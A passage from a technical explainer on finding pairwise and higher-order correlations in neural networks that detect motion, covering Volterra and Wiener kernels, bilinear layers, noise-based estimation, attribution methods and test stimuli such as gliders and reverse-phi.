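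Replacing the rectifier with a smooth approximation doesn't solve the problem. A common choice is ln(1 + e^{kz})/k, which follows the rectifier more closely as k grows. With b = −1 and k = 1, the pairwise kernel predicts 0.20 for the bright dot moving right, and the output is 0.24. With k = 10, it predicts 0.0005, and the output is 0.86. A closer approximation makes the curvature at the bias a worse guide to what happens when an input crosses the kink.

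A polynomial fitted over the whole range of inputs would capture the crossing, as the exact polynomial for a thresholded unit did earlier, but its coefficients would depend on the inputs used to fit it. Kernels estimated from a network's responses work the same way.

### Recurrent and stacked networks

A recurrent network has no fixed window. Part of its state at each step comes from its state one step earlier, so old inputs continue to have an effect. The simplest case is a single unit:

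h(t) = σ(b + u·h(t−1) + w·x(t))

Expanding the network around its resting value with no input gives the linear kernel σ′·w·a^τ, where a = u·σ′ and the derivatives σ′ and σ″ are taken at that point. The product x(t)·x(t−τ) has weight σ″·w²·a^τ for τ ≥ 1. If a is ½, this weight halves with each additional step of delay. If |a| is 1 or more, the influence of old inputs does not fade, and the expansion is useless over long periods.

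*Understanding Recurrent Neural Networks Using Nonequilibrium Response Theory* (Lim, 2021) derives a Volterra series for a more general recurrent network, with many hidden units, continuous time and random noise in the hidden state. The series gives the network's output averaged over the noise. Lim treats the input as a small disturbance and calculates its effect order by order. The linear kernel gives the change in the average output at one time caused by a brief, weak input at an earlier time, and the higher kernels do the same for combinations of inputs.

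Every kernel depends only on how the network behaves when it receives no input. The noise makes the idle network fluctuate, and each kernel equals a correlation between the output and a particular function of the hidden states at earlier times. Physicists use the same principle to predict a material's response to a small push from its spontaneous fluctuations. Lim proves that the series converges and that no other Volterra series gives the same output. The proof requires a sufficiently weak input and activation functions with convergent Taylor series, which excludes rectified units. Lim's method is also less convenient than Wray and Green's formula, since a researcher must still work out the correlations of the idle network and can't simply insert the weights.

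Lim also shows how kernels combine when one network feeds another. Ignoring time for a moment, let the first network put out v = g₁x + g₂x² and the second f₁v + f₂v². Substituting one into the other gives

f₁g₁·x + (f₁g₂ + f₂g₁²)·x² + 2f₂g₁g₂·x³ + f₂g₂²·x⁴

The squared term has two sources. The second network can pass on a product formed by the first, or it can multiply two signals that the first has only filtered. These contributions can cancel if they have opposite signs, leaving the stack with no pairwise kernel even though both parts have one. The stack also has a triple term, which neither part has alone. When time is included, each coefficient becomes a kernel and the products become sums or integrals over the delays. Lim counts N + M kernels for a stack whose parts have orders up to N and M, but the order can reach N·M, since cubing a cube gives a ninth power.

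### How fast the kernels grow

A kernel of order n over d inputs has dⁿ entries. Two sensors with two delays each make four inputs, which give 16 pairwise entries and 64 triple ones. A clip of 16 greyscale frames of 112 by 112 pixels has 200,704 inputs, which give about 40 billion pairwise entries and 8 quadrillion triple ones. The order of the factors doesn't matter, so many of these entries are duplicates, but removing them reduces the count only by a factor of about 2 for pairs and 6 for triples. According to *VNODE* (2025), this growth limited Volterra filters to second order in practice.

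For a network with one hidden layer, a researcher can use Wray and Green's formula to calculate only the entries of interest from the weights, without writing out the whole table. These might be the entries for neighbouring pixels one frame apart. In a deep network, even a single entry is a sum over many routes through the layers, and the number of routes grows with depth and order.

### Layers whose correlations are exact

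Wray and Green suggested replacing tanh with a polynomial. If σ has degree four, the series stops at fourth order and is exact for inputs of any size. Bilinear layers apply a similar idea to language models. These models commonly use gated layers, in which each hidden unit multiplies one weighted sum of its inputs by a nonlinear function of another. A bilinear layer leaves out the nonlinear function:

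(w·x)·(v·x) = Σᵢₖ wᵢ·vₖ·xᵢ·xₖ

The output is a weighted sum of pairwise products, and the weights can be calculated exactly. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) collect the weights for a chosen output into a table called an interaction matrix. They split this matrix into eigenvectors, which are input patterns that contribute independently to the output. Each pattern contributes its squared match with the input, multiplied by a number called its eigenvalue, and the output is the sum of these contributions.

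Two bilinear units can implement the correlator using the signals A, A′, B and B′ from the energy model, where the prime marks a delayed signal. One unit multiplies A′ by B, the other multiplies A by B′, and the output subtracts the second product from the first. The interaction matrix has two eigenvalues of +½, with the patterns A′ + B and A − B′, and two of −½, with the patterns A + B′ and A′ − B. These patterns are the four filters of the energy model, so the analysis turns a circuit that multiplies into an equivalent one that squares. It correctly describes the function the layer computes but cannot show which of the two circuits the layer contains. Because each eigenvalue occurs twice, other pairs of filters would fit equally well, and only the total rightward and leftward energies are fixed.

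Pearce and colleagues checked the method on a puzzle with a known solution. In the puzzle, a network had learned to label images of handwritten digits by whether they resembled a hidden target image or its negative. Earlier solvers had needed the original dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and found one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector computed the similarity to the target. Their method does not work on the puzzle's original network, which was not bilinear.

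Pearce and colleagues also found a circuit in a small language model that reverses sentiment after words such as "not". An approximation using the circuit's two largest eigenvectors correlated at 0.66 with the activation of the feature being explained. They say they cherry-picked this circuit. Their analysis did not use weights alone, because they needed features extracted from recorded activations to choose which outputs to explain in a deep model. A bilinear layer in a transformer also processes one position at a time, so it can multiply information from different times only after attention has brought it together.

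### What readable layers cost

Pearce and colleagues compared bilinear layers with SwiGLU, a widely used gated layer, in a six-layer language model with about 30 million weights. After equal amounts of training data, the loss (prediction error) was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's loss with 6 percent less data. With equal training time, the losses were almost identical, at 1.337 for bilinear layers and 1.336 for SwiGLU. The difference may be larger in other settings. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports that bilinear layers perform worse than gated ones in some settings, and proposes a modified activation function to close the gap.

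Volterra networks make the products part of the design and can go beyond pairs. Roheda and Krim (2020), in *Conquering the CNN Over-Parameterization Dilemma*, classified actions in video by multiplying pixel values from different frames. To avoid enormous kernels, they stacked second-order layers, each of which doubles the highest order, so two layers reach fourth order and three reach eighth. Yun, Krim and Bao (2026), in *Learning with Volterra Neural Networks*, build each order from a few powers of weighted sums:

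f(x) = Σᵣ Σᵢ γᵣᵢ·(wᵣᵢ·x)ʳ

The kernel of order r is then a sum of products of weights, as in Wray and Green's formula, with γᵣᵢ in place of cⱼ·σ⁽ʳ⁾(bⱼ)/r!. Each order has its own weights here, whereas a unit in an ordinary network uses the same input weights for its pairwise and triple kernels. The filters that Yun, Krim and Bao describe in *kVNN* (2026) each use one squared sum for images and four for video. Four is also the smallest number of squares that can make an exact correlator, because the correlator's interaction matrix has four nonzero eigenvalues.

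In their own tests, Yun and colleagues found no loss of accuracy. On UCF101, a collection of short clips of human actions, their larger third-order network classified 92.7 percent correctly, compared with 90.3 percent for an earlier Volterra network of similar size. On ImageNet photographs, replacing the convolutional layers of an existing network raised accuracy from 81.3 to 81.6 percent. The video result is only partly relevant to motion detection, because half of the network received optical flow, an estimate of motion already computed by another algorithm. The kernels in that half describe products of velocities rather than of brightness.

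A deep network can be hard to read as a whole even when each layer is exact. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) describes transformers in which all the layers, including attention, are polynomial, and reports that they perform comparably to standard ones on language. The full table of weights for a deep one can still be too large to write out, so the method stores a small table for each layer and calculates what it needs from those.

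Most networks that people want to understand do not have such layers. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that deployed language models still use gated layers with a nonlinear function by default, and that these layers have no exact table of this kind. Success in reading a network designed to be readable is weak evidence that the same can be done with ordinary networks, which are harder to read. Pearce and colleagues converted TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion weights, by gradually removing the nonlinear function during further training. Its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained for just as long without the change. However, the kernels of a converted model describe the network after its weights have changed, and the original may have relied on different correlations.

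## Estimating correlations from recorded activations

Calculating kernels from weights fails for rectified units and becomes unmanageable in deep networks. Researchers can avoid both problems by feeding the network random inputs, recording a unit's activation, and averaging. Neuroscientists developed this method, called reverse correlation or white-noise analysis, to study nerve cells, whose wiring they often could not see.

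### The procedure

To find which pairwise products affect a hidden unit:

1. Give every sensor a new random contrast at every time step, independent of all the others, from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Record the unit's activation f at each step, along with the recent inputs that could have affected it. Call these x₁, x₂ and so on, where each xᵢ is one sensor's signal at one delay.
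3. For every pair of inputs, multiply f by xᵢxⱼ − δᵢⱼ and average over all time steps. Here δᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are the same input and 0 otherwise.

The averages form a table M. If the unit computes x₁x₂, the entry for that pair is the average of x₁²x₂², which is 1, and the entries for all other pairs are 0. Subtracting δ changes only the entries that pair an input with itself. Without the subtraction, a unit with a constant activation of 1 would seem to respond to the square of every input, because each xᵢ² averages 1.

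### Why Gaussian noise works

Let φ be the probability density of the noise. For a single input, φ is proportional to e^(−x²/2), so its first derivative is −xφ and its second is (x² − 1)φ. For several independent inputs, the density is a product of such factors, and differentiating it once by each of two different inputs gives xᵢxⱼφ. Writing ∂ᵢ for the derivative with respect to xᵢ, both cases fit one formula:

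∂ᵢ∂ⱼφ = (xᵢxⱼ − δᵢⱼ)·φ

With E for the average over the noise, it follows that

E[f·(xᵢxⱼ − δᵢⱼ)] = ∫ f·(∂ᵢ∂ⱼφ) dx = ∫ (∂ᵢ∂ⱼf)·φ dx = E[∂ᵢ∂ⱼf]

The middle step integrates by parts twice, moving both derivatives from φ to f. The boundary terms vanish because φ falls to zero much faster than an ordinary network's activation can grow.

Each entry of M is therefore the mean second derivative of the activation. Wray and Green's formula uses the second derivative only at the unit's bias, whereas M averages it over all the values the unit's weighted sum takes under the noise, so the method can handle rectified units. The kink contributes an infinitely narrow spike of area 1 to the second derivative, and the average over that spike is the probability density of the weighted sum at the kink.

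For independent inputs a and b, the unit max(0, a + b) has an entry of 0.282 in M for the product ab. This is the density of a + b at zero, 1/√(4π), since the sum has variance 2. The entry for max(0, a − b) is −0.282 because the derivative with respect to b changes sign. Subtracting the second unit from the first gives an entry of 0.564. If a is the delayed signal from one sensor and b is the undelayed signal from its neighbour, this difference acts as one of the correlator's two multipliers.

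The difference equals b, which averages to zero over time, plus a term with the sign of ab and the size of the smaller of |a| and |b|. The product ab accounts for 88 percent of the variance of this second term, and products of four or more signals account for the rest, so the multiplication is only approximate.

### The estimate depends on the strength of the noise

For noise with standard deviation η, the procedure averages f·(xᵢxⱼ − η²δᵢⱼ) and divides by η⁴. Applied to max(0, a + b − 1), the rectified unit for which the weight formula gives no pairwise kernel at all, it gives:

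| Standard deviation of the noise | Entry for ab |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.021 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.13 |

Weak noise rarely reaches the kink, so the entry is close to the zero that the weight formula gives, while stronger noise crosses the kink often. Each value describes how the unit behaves for one range of inputs, so none of them is the unit's true pairwise kernel.

Kernels estimated from Gaussian noise are called Wiener kernels, to distinguish them from the Volterra kernels of the power series. Mano and Clark (2017) point out in *Graphics Processing Unit-Accelerated Code for Computing Second-Order Wiener Kernels and Spike-Triggered Covariance* that the second-order Wiener kernel is an unbiased estimate of the Volterra kernel if the response contains no higher orders. (Their formula has an extra factor of ½ because their table counts each product of two different inputs twice.)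 If there are higher orders, some of them bias the estimate. For example, a unit that computes a³b contains only a fourfold product, but its second-order entry for ab is 3η².

Repeating the measurement at several noise strengths helps detect such leaks. An exact pairwise product gives the same entry at every strength, but the entry for a³b quadruples when the noise strength doubles. *Single neuron computation* reports a similar effect in model nerve cells with complicated thresholds, where even the shape of the recovered features can change with the variance of the noise.

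The derivation extends to triple correlations. For three different inputs, the mean third derivative is the average of f·xᵢxⱼxₖ. For a product such as a²b, it is the average of f·(a² − 1)b. This average is 0.11 for the unit max(0, a + b − 1) and 0 for the same unit without the threshold of 1.

### From the table to the filters

M for a realistic unit has too many entries to read one by one, but its eigenvectors give a shorter description, as they did for bilinear layers. If a unit's activation depends on its inputs only through a few weighted sums, M has at most that many nonzero eigenvalues, and the corresponding eigenvectors are combinations of the filters that compute those sums. *What causes a neuron to spike?* uses the same property to find the few features that a nerve cell responds to.

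For the difference between max(0, a + b) and max(0, a − b), M has zeros on the diagonal and 0.564 off it. Its eigenvalues are +0.564, with the pattern a + b, and −0.564, with the pattern a − b. These patterns are the network's two filters. The signs of the eigenvalues mean that, on average, a strong match of either sign raises the activation if it is with a + b and lowers it if it is with a − b.

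The eigenvectors matched the filters exactly, because the filters are at right angles to each other. For max(0, a) + max(0, a + b), the filters are a and a + b, but the eigenvectors are a + 0.52b and b − 0.52a. Mano and Clark show the same in a simulated neuron that adds the outputs of two rectified filters. The average input before a spike was a mixture of the two filters. The eigenvectors did not match the filters either, but Mano and Clark could reconstruct both filters by combining the eigenvectors.

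The analysis can also miss a filter. For example, M is zero for a tanh unit without a bias, because such a unit has no even-order kernels. The simpler average of f·xᵢ, which gives the mean first derivative, would reveal the unit's filter. But this average is zero for every input to a pure correlator, so researchers usually calculate both it and M.

*Fundamental principles of cortical computation* (2016) applied this kind of analysis to units in one layer of an artificial neural network for images, using 500,000 random frames of 10 by 10 pixels. Each of the four units it describes had several excitatory and several suppressive features.

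### Finding the layer that multiplies

Repeating the measurement at each layer can locate where the network first multiplies signals from different times. Averaging is linear, so the table for a unit's weighted sum is the same weighted sum of the tables of the units that feed it. Any difference between that table and the table for the unit's activation comes from the unit's own nonlinear function.

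The relevant entries combine two sensors at two delays and change when the delays are swapped. In the two-unit network with rectified units and biases of −1, the weighted sums in the hidden layer have no such entries, but the activations do. With noise of standard deviation 1, the first hidden unit has an entry of 0.22 for s₁(t−1)s₂(t) and 0 for s₁(t)s₂(t−1). The second unit has these two values swapped. The hidden layer therefore forms the products, and the output layer only combines them by subtracting one unit's activation from the other's.

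This test should use individual units, because contributions with opposite signs can cancel in a layer's average. Activations in a recurrent layer return to the same units at every step, so finding a product there shows which layer multiplied the signals but not at which step.

### How many samples it takes

With 10,000 samples, the entry of 0.282 for max(0, a + b) has a standard error of 0.017. For an artificial network, there is a cheaper way to get the same number. Integrating by parts once instead of twice gives

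E[xᵢ·∂ⱼf] = E[∂ᵢ∂ⱼf] for noise with standard deviation 1

The gradient ∂ⱼf is the weight that input j has at that moment. The average on the left measures how this weight changes with input i, as it does when the two inputs are multiplied. Standard software calculates the gradient with respect to every input in one backward pass, and the gradient of a rectified unit exists everywhere except at the kink. In this example, the gradient method needs about one-seventh as many samples for the same precision.

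Estimating eigenvalues takes more data as the number of inputs grows. With d inputs and N samples, where N is much larger than d, chance alone produces eigenvalues up to roughly 2√(d/N) times the unit's root-mean-square activation. For 2,000 inputs and 2 million samples, that limit is about 6 percent of the root-mean-square activation. For inputs as large as the 16-frame clip in the previous section, reaching the same limit would take about 200 million random clips.

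Chance patterns in M can look convincing because errors are correlated across many of its entries. Mano and Clark recommend shifting the recorded responses in time relative to the stimulus, which destroys any real relationship between them, and then rerunning the analysis. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the entries and eigenvalues get by chance. At 100 seconds per run, 10,000 repetitions would take more than ten days. Their code for graphics processors is over 100 times faster, so it takes only a few hours.

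Borji and Lin (2019) illustrate these demands in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*. They fed random images to a network trained on handwritten digits and averaged the images that it assigned to each digit. The averages began to resemble digits after about 10,000 images. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of photographs, a million random images were too few, and the best network they tried assigned none of them to 564 of the categories. These were first-order averages, which cannot reveal a correlator. Borji and Lin left second-order analysis to later work.

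Estimating only selected entries of the kernel takes less work. *Improved Volterra Kernel Methods with Applications to the Visual System* (Miller, Vildavski and Norcia, 2008) divides the kernel into slices, each with a fixed interval between the two inputs. The interval specifies the kind of interaction, and the values along the slice give its time course. For neighbouring sensors, the slices for intervals of +1 and −1 steps are enough to find a one-step correlator.

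### Natural inputs

A network trained on natural video has never processed white noise, so the kernels that describe its responses to noise may not describe its responses to natural video. But averaging over natural clips instead gives misleading results, because the clips contain correlations of their own.

Suppose a unit merely passes on the signal s₂(t) from the earlier scene with rare bright points, which moves left or right equally often. For rightward motion, s₁(t−1) equals s₂(t), so multiplying the activation by s₁(t−1)s₂(t) gives the cube of one contrast, which averages 6. For leftward motion the average is 0, so the overall average is 3. Multiplying the activation by the mirror product s₁(t)s₂(t−1) gives an average of 0. Anyone who read these averages as kernel entries would wrongly conclude that the unit multiplies its inputs as half a correlator does.

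There are partial remedies. If the inputs are correlated but still Gaussian, with covariance matrix C, the procedure returns C·M·C, and multiplying by the inverse of C on both sides recovers M. This multiplication amplifies errors wherever the inputs vary little, as in the fine detail of natural images. For other distributions, a researcher can fit the weights of single signals and products jointly by least squares. In the example above, the fit correctly assigns a weight of 1 to s₂(t) and 0 to every product. Higher-order products left out of the fit can still distort the pairwise weights. *Spike-triggered covariance* (Samengo and Gollisch, 2012) notes that the eigenvector analysis was originally guaranteed to work only for Gaussian stimuli, and extends it to some others.

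One can also add weak Gaussian noise to a natural clip and correlate the activation with the noise alone. The derivation still holds, and the result is the mean second derivative near that clip. Comparing the tables from different clips shows how much the unit's pairwise kernel depends on the scene.

### A recurrent network trained on motion-sensitive neurons

*Motion detection based on recurrent network dynamics* (2014) describes what such an analysis can recover from a trained network and what it leaves out. The researchers had recorded from neurons in the middle temporal area of monkeys' brains, many of which are selective for direction, as the monkeys watched dots moving at seven speeds in two directions. They trained a recurrent network with 750 inputs, 300 hidden units and 26 outputs to reproduce the responses of 26 of these neurons over about the first 93 milliseconds. Its inputs were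 random patterns that shifted sideways at each 13-millisecond step. Every unit had the same one-step delay, so any longer delays had to come from signals circulating in the hidden layer.

The researchers then presented the trained network with 2 million noise stimuli. The first-order average for an output unit carried little information, as expected of a unit that responds equally to light and dark patterns. Of the 13 most informative filters for an example unit, six were tuned to the preferred direction and raised the activation, and six were tuned to the opposite direction and lowered it. A filter and its negative had about the same effect.

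The first two excitatory and first two suppressive filters resembled those in Adelson and Bergen's energy model, with pairs of slanted filters that were out of phase. The other eight were arranged similarly but responded to finer patterns. Unlike in the energy model, the suppressive filters were not mirror images of the excitatory ones and responded to a broader range of motion.

To test this description, the researchers modeled each output unit by passing the stimulus through the unit's 13 filters, applying a measured nonlinear function to each filter's output, and adding the results. They compared these models and the full network with the recorded neurons, using new moving patterns.

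| Share of the variation between neurons explained (R²) | Full network | Filter models |
|---|---|---|
| Direction selectivity | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Speed tuning | 0.84 | 0.61 |

The filter models were direction-selective, but less so than the neurons they modeled, especially for the most selective neurons. They also underestimated how quickly selectivity grew over the first few steps of motion. Using up to 100 filters instead of 13 did not help, nor did letting the four filters in each group interact. The researchers concluded that the neurons and the network depend on correlations of third and higher order.

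That conclusion is plausible, but the test doesn't identify which higher-order correlations matter. The researchers could not estimate the full interaction among all 13 filters. They also measured the filters using noise that did not move, then tested them on moving patterns. If motion puts the hidden layer into a different state, the effective filters may change. Such a change counts as a higher-order effect in a Volterra series, but its mechanism differs from that of a unit that directly multiplies three signals.

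The hidden units had slanted filters too, so the network was already multiplying signals in the hidden layer. The researchers tried to predict each hidden unit's preferred speed from its connections. They took the distance between the unit's direct input and the input arriving one step later through other hidden units, and divided it by the 13-millisecond delay. The predictions were widely scattered and had the wrong direction for many units, so one pass through the recurrent connections was not enough to explain what the units computed.

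In a follow-up, *Recurrent Network Dynamics; a Link between Form and Motion*, Joukes, Yu and colleagues (2017) studied neurons that respond to static patterns with correlations among three or four points. Filter models reproduced some of the neurons' preferences for the patterns used in fitting but generally failed on new ones. A recurrent network did well on both, with average correlations of 0.88 for the fitted patterns and 0.81 for the new ones. The filters were estimated from structured patterns and limited recordings, so poor estimates may explain part of the filter models' failure. Although the network was trained only on static patterns, many of its hidden units were also tuned to motion. A network can therefore develop sensitivity to correlations across time that its training task never required.

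### Weights that depend on the input

A rectified network can also be described without kernels, as a linear filter whose weights depend on the input. For any given input, each unit is either on or off, and as long as no unit switches, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, used this description to reduce a large network to small circuits. Earlier researchers had trained the three-layer network to predict how cells in a salamander's retina respond to natural movies. All of its delays were in the first layer, which applied eight filters spanning 40 time steps at each of 36 by 36 positions, making 10,368 units.

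Tanaka and colleagues wrote the output as a sum over these units of each unit's filtered input times an effective weight. To calculate the weight, they scaled the stimulus gradually from zero to full strength and averaged the output's gradient with respect to the unit over that range. This attribution method, called integrated gradients, assigns ab/2 to each input of a product ab, so the product isn't counted twice.

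The artificial stimuli made the sum much shorter. A flash that fills the whole field gives every position the same input, which leaves eight contributions, one per filter. A moving bar leaves 288. Tanaka and colleagues kept the largest contributions and explained four known responses of the retina:

| Response | Reduced circuit |
|---|---|
| A burst when one of a series of regular flashes is missing | Two filters for brightening and one for darkening |
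| An earlier response to a larger drop in brightness | Fast excitation by darkening, cut short by slower inhibition |
| A burst when a moving bar reverses | One type of filter whose effective weights change sign, and another that inhibits late responses |
| A response shifted towards the front of a moving bar | Excitation, with inhibition that depends on direction and cuts off the trailing edge |

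The burst after a missing flash comes later when the flashes are further apart, so the circuit must retain information about their timing. One of the two brightening filters has a long tail and adds up several flashes, so it contributes most when they are close together. The other filter peaks later and responds only to the last flash. Together, the two filters shift the burst in the right direction, whereas earlier models had failed to shift its peak correctly.

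For the reversing bar, the filtered inputs cancel if the weights are fixed, so no fixed linear combination can produce the burst. The burst occurs because the effective weights rapidly change sign. This change clearly indicates that signals interact, but they do so in the later layers, which the reduced circuit replaces with effective weights. The circuit shows which delays matter and whether each filter excites or inhibits, but not how the network calculates the weights, so a researcher would still need to measure how they vary with each input.

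The circuits for the last three responses broadly agree with earlier models of the retina, which supports the method. The circuit for the missing flash is new, and Tanaka and colleagues present it as a hypothesis to test in real retinas.

### Units that respond to an absence

Inhibition was essential in several of these circuits, but many methods find only what excites a unit. For example, in *Characterisation of nonlinear receptive fields of visual neurons by convolutional neural network*, Ukita, Yoshida and Ohki (2019) trained networks to predict the responses of visual neurons, then searched for images that maximized the predicted response, which cannot reveal patterns that lower it. Repeating the search from different starting points showed whether a neuron still responded when its preferred pattern was shifted or rotated, without assuming that its response was second-order.

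For a correlator, this means missing the half that it subtracts. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem in *What is Missing?* with a small network they built by hand. Its first layer detected rightward and leftward motion by comparing neighbouring pixels in two consecutive frames. One output subtracted leftward from rightward motion, and another averaged the two.

Hesse and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a clip of rightward motion and also looked for the patch of video that activated the subtracting output most. Both methods highlighted only rightward motion. Leftward motion was absent from the clip, so it couldn't receive any attribution, and the patch with the highest activation naturally excluded it. Leftward motion did appear, with a negative score, when they applied attribution to a clip with motion in both directions. It also appeared in the patch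 with the lowest activation.

Noise analysis can also detect patterns that lower the activation, because they produce negative entries and eigenvalues. Even if a rectifier sets the correlator's negative outputs to zero, the entries for its two products only shrink from +1 and −1 to +½ and −½. With a high threshold, however, the unit outputs zero for most of the noise, and suppression becomes hard to detect. It is therefore better to record the weighted sum before the rectifier, which is also where Hesse and colleagues search for the lowest value.

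They also found suppression in trained image classifiers. For each unit in the last layer before the output of VGG19, an older convolutional network, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner. The average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with a patch chosen for its low activation. In a vision transformer, the averages were −0.14, −0.18 and −0.24. These tests used still images, so they do not measure how often units trained on video respond to the absence of motion in a particular direction.

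## Test stimuli that separate one correlation from another

Noise analysis searches for many correlations at once, so it needs a large number of samples. A researcher who suspects a particular correlation can instead build a stimulus that contains it but not the alternatives, and check whether the network's output indicates motion. If it does, the network must be sensitive to that correlation or to another one in the stimulus, and it is hard to know which others the stimulus contains.

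The table gives the average outputs of three detectors from earlier sections for six stimuli. R is the correlator. The triple detector T multiplies one earlier value by two later ones, and U multiplies two earlier values by one later value. All delays are one step, and the random patterns and gliders contain only +1 and −1.

| Stimulus | R | T | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad sine wave drifting slowly right | Positive | 0 | 0 |
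| Random pattern moving right | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Random pattern moving right, inverted at every step | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Diverging glider | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Converging glider | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Stationary sawtooth (−1, 0, +1, repeated from left to right) | 0 | −⅔ | −⅔ |

### Drifting waves

A drifting sine wave has one direction, one spatial frequency and one temporal frequency, so researchers can vary each separately and plot how a unit's response changes. Sine waves are less useful for separating correlations of different orders, because triple correlations do not affect the average response, and pairwise and fourfold products can both signal direction. Changing the contrast helps if the network responds smoothly. For faint waves, doubling the contrast multiplies the pairwise part of the output by 4 and the fourfold part by 16. Changing the contrast doesn't help with rectified units that have no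 biases, because doubling their input doubles their output.

de Jong, Paredes-Vallés and de Croon (2020), in *How Do Neural Networks Estimate Optical Flow?*, used waves to study FlowNetS, an early network trained to estimate the motion at every point of an image from two consecutive frames. They retrained a slightly simplified version on about 22,000 pairs of synthetic images, in which chairs move over natural backgrounds. They then concentrated on the deepest layer, which feeds the network's first, coarse motion estimate.

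For each filter in that layer, they found the wave that activated it most and measured how the response fell as they varied the wave's direction and frequencies. They fitted these measurements with a model with two steps, a Gabor filter (a wave that fades out smoothly in space and time) and then a rectifier. Neuroscientists use Gabor filters to describe cells in the visual cortex, and these filters are similar to the slanted filters of the energy model.

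Of the layer's 1,024 filters, 592 responded to the waves, and the fit was good for most of them. The average fitting error was 4.7 in the first layer, 3.4 in the second, and between 1.4 and 1.7 in the third to sixth, so the first two layers were not tuned to motion in this way.

The filters that fitted badly had several patterns of response:

- Some edge-sensitive filters also responded to waves at 180° to the preferred one, where the fitted filter predicts no response. de Jong and colleagues suggest that these filters ignore whether an edge runs from light to dark or from dark to light.
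- Two filters had only a weak preference for any direction.
- Some had two or more separate peaks, which may reflect sensitivity to one surface passing in front of another.
- Others had responses too noisy to interpret.

The fitting procedure also could not distinguish filters for uniform motion from filters for expansion or rotation, which de Jong and colleagues identified with a separate analysis. The 432 filters that did not respond to the waves may respond to other stimuli.

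Temporal tuning was broad, with a median width of 0.27 cycles per frame out of a usable range of 0.5. De Jong and colleagues attribute this to the two-frame input and expect that more frames would sharpen it. Many filters preferred frequencies close to 0.5 cycles per frame. At exactly 0.5, the wave shifts by half a period between frames, so every light stripe turns dark and the wave looks the same whichever way it moves.

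In *But Still It Moves*, Rideaux and Welchman (2020) used waves to examine MotionNet, a small network that classifies the direction and speed of a moving image. They made 64,000 six-frame clips by moving patches of 200 photographs in eight directions at eight speeds. The trained network classified about 80 percent of new clips correctly, compared with 1.6 percent by chance.

More of its first-layer units preferred horizontal and vertical motion than diagonal motion, even though all eight directions were equally common in training. After training on photographs rotated by 45°, the preference shifted to the diagonals. It disappeared when the training clips showed round dots and returned when the dots were stretched. A unit's direction tuning can therefore reflect the shapes in the training images as well as their motion.

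Waves can also show how speed tuning develops between layers. In *Exploring and explaining properties of motion processing in biological brains*, Rideaux and Welchman (2021) trained a version of the network that estimates horizontal and vertical velocity directly. Second-layer units that preferred slow motion received most of their input from first-layer units tuned to fine patterns that change slowly. This combination makes sense because a wave's speed is its temporal frequency divided by its spatial frequency, so fine patterns that change slowly also move slowly.

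### Random patterns with a chosen triple correlation

A stimulus that tests for triple correlations must not contain pairwise ones. Gliders are random black-and-white patterns that meet this requirement. In the gliders that Chen and colleagues used with flies, the product of three pixels from two neighbouring positions always has the same sign.

To make a converging glider, fill the first frame with random values of +1 and −1. Then calculate each pixel of the next frame by multiplying the previous value at the same position by the previous value of its left-hand neighbour:

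s₂(t) = s₁(t−1)·s₂(t−1)

The product s₁(t−1)·s₂(t−1)·s₂(t) is always +1, but no two of the three values are correlated. For example, s₁(t−1)·s₂(t) equals s₂(t−1), which averages 0. A diverging glider follows the rule s₂(t) = s₁(t−1)·s₁(t), so each frame starts with a random pixel at the left edge and the rule determines the rest.

Gliders also contain higher-order correlations. When two triples of the converging glider share a pixel, multiplying them cancels that pixel and leaves a product of four values that is also always +1. A researcher can remove the effect of this four-value correlation by comparing the glider with a second version whose triple product is always −1. The second version is statistically the same as the first with black and white exchanged, so even-order terms contribute equally to the average output for both, and any difference between the averages must come from odd-order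 terms.

For a trained network, a difference would therefore show that the output depends on odd-order correlations, so the network can't be purely pairwise. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that the output doesn't depend on them, because each glider tests only a few arrangements of pixels and the network may use other delays or distances.

In *A set of high-order spatiotemporal stimuli that elicit motion and reverse-phi percepts*, Hu and Victor (2010) created stimuli with third- and fourth-order correlations but no pairwise ones, and people saw motion in them. Clark and colleagues report that flies and humans stay sensitive to specific triple correlations even after their visual systems combine the signals from light and dark edges. Adding the light-edge detector R + T + U to the dark-edge detector R − T − U with equal weights would remove this sensitivity, because the sum is 2R,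 which doesn't respond to these triple correlations.

However, responses to a few gliders are not enough to identify a mechanism. Fitzgerald and Clark note that the fly's measured responses are consistent with many motion models, which is one reason they tuned their circuits for accuracy instead of fitting them to those responses.

Other stimuli can help locate the nonlinear step. Chubb and Sperling (1991) describe moving textures for which every correlator has an expected output of zero, whatever nonlinear transformation over time is first applied to each point's signal. The simplest way to detect the motion is to filter the image in space, rectify the result, and then compare signals across time. A network that responds to these textures probably has a rectifying stage between its spatial filters and its motion comparison.

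### Reverse-phi

Reverse-phi inverts the contrast of a moving pattern at every step. How this affects a product of values from two successive frames depends on how many values come from each frame:

| Values from each frame | Effect on the average product | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Odd number from both | Changes sign | Pair of values one step apart |
| Even number from both | Stays the same | Two values from each frame |
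| Odd from one, even from the other | Averages to zero | Triple product in T or U |

Pairwise products of values two steps apart also keep their sign, because the pattern has returned to its original contrast. A network with a long memory can therefore receive conflicting signals about direction.

If a network's output matches the true direction, it isn't relying mainly on pairs one step apart, whereas an output in the opposite direction means it must be using the sign of the contrast and not just its magnitude. In many cases, the reversed motion is present in the stimulus. In Anstis Lab's *Reverse Phi*, for example, dots move clockwise but alternate between black and white, so the motion energy goes counterclockwise. According to *Second-order reversed phi* (Lu and Sperling, 1999), the reversal is a mathematical property of many such stimuli, and the real problem is to explain how people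 can perceive the forward motion.

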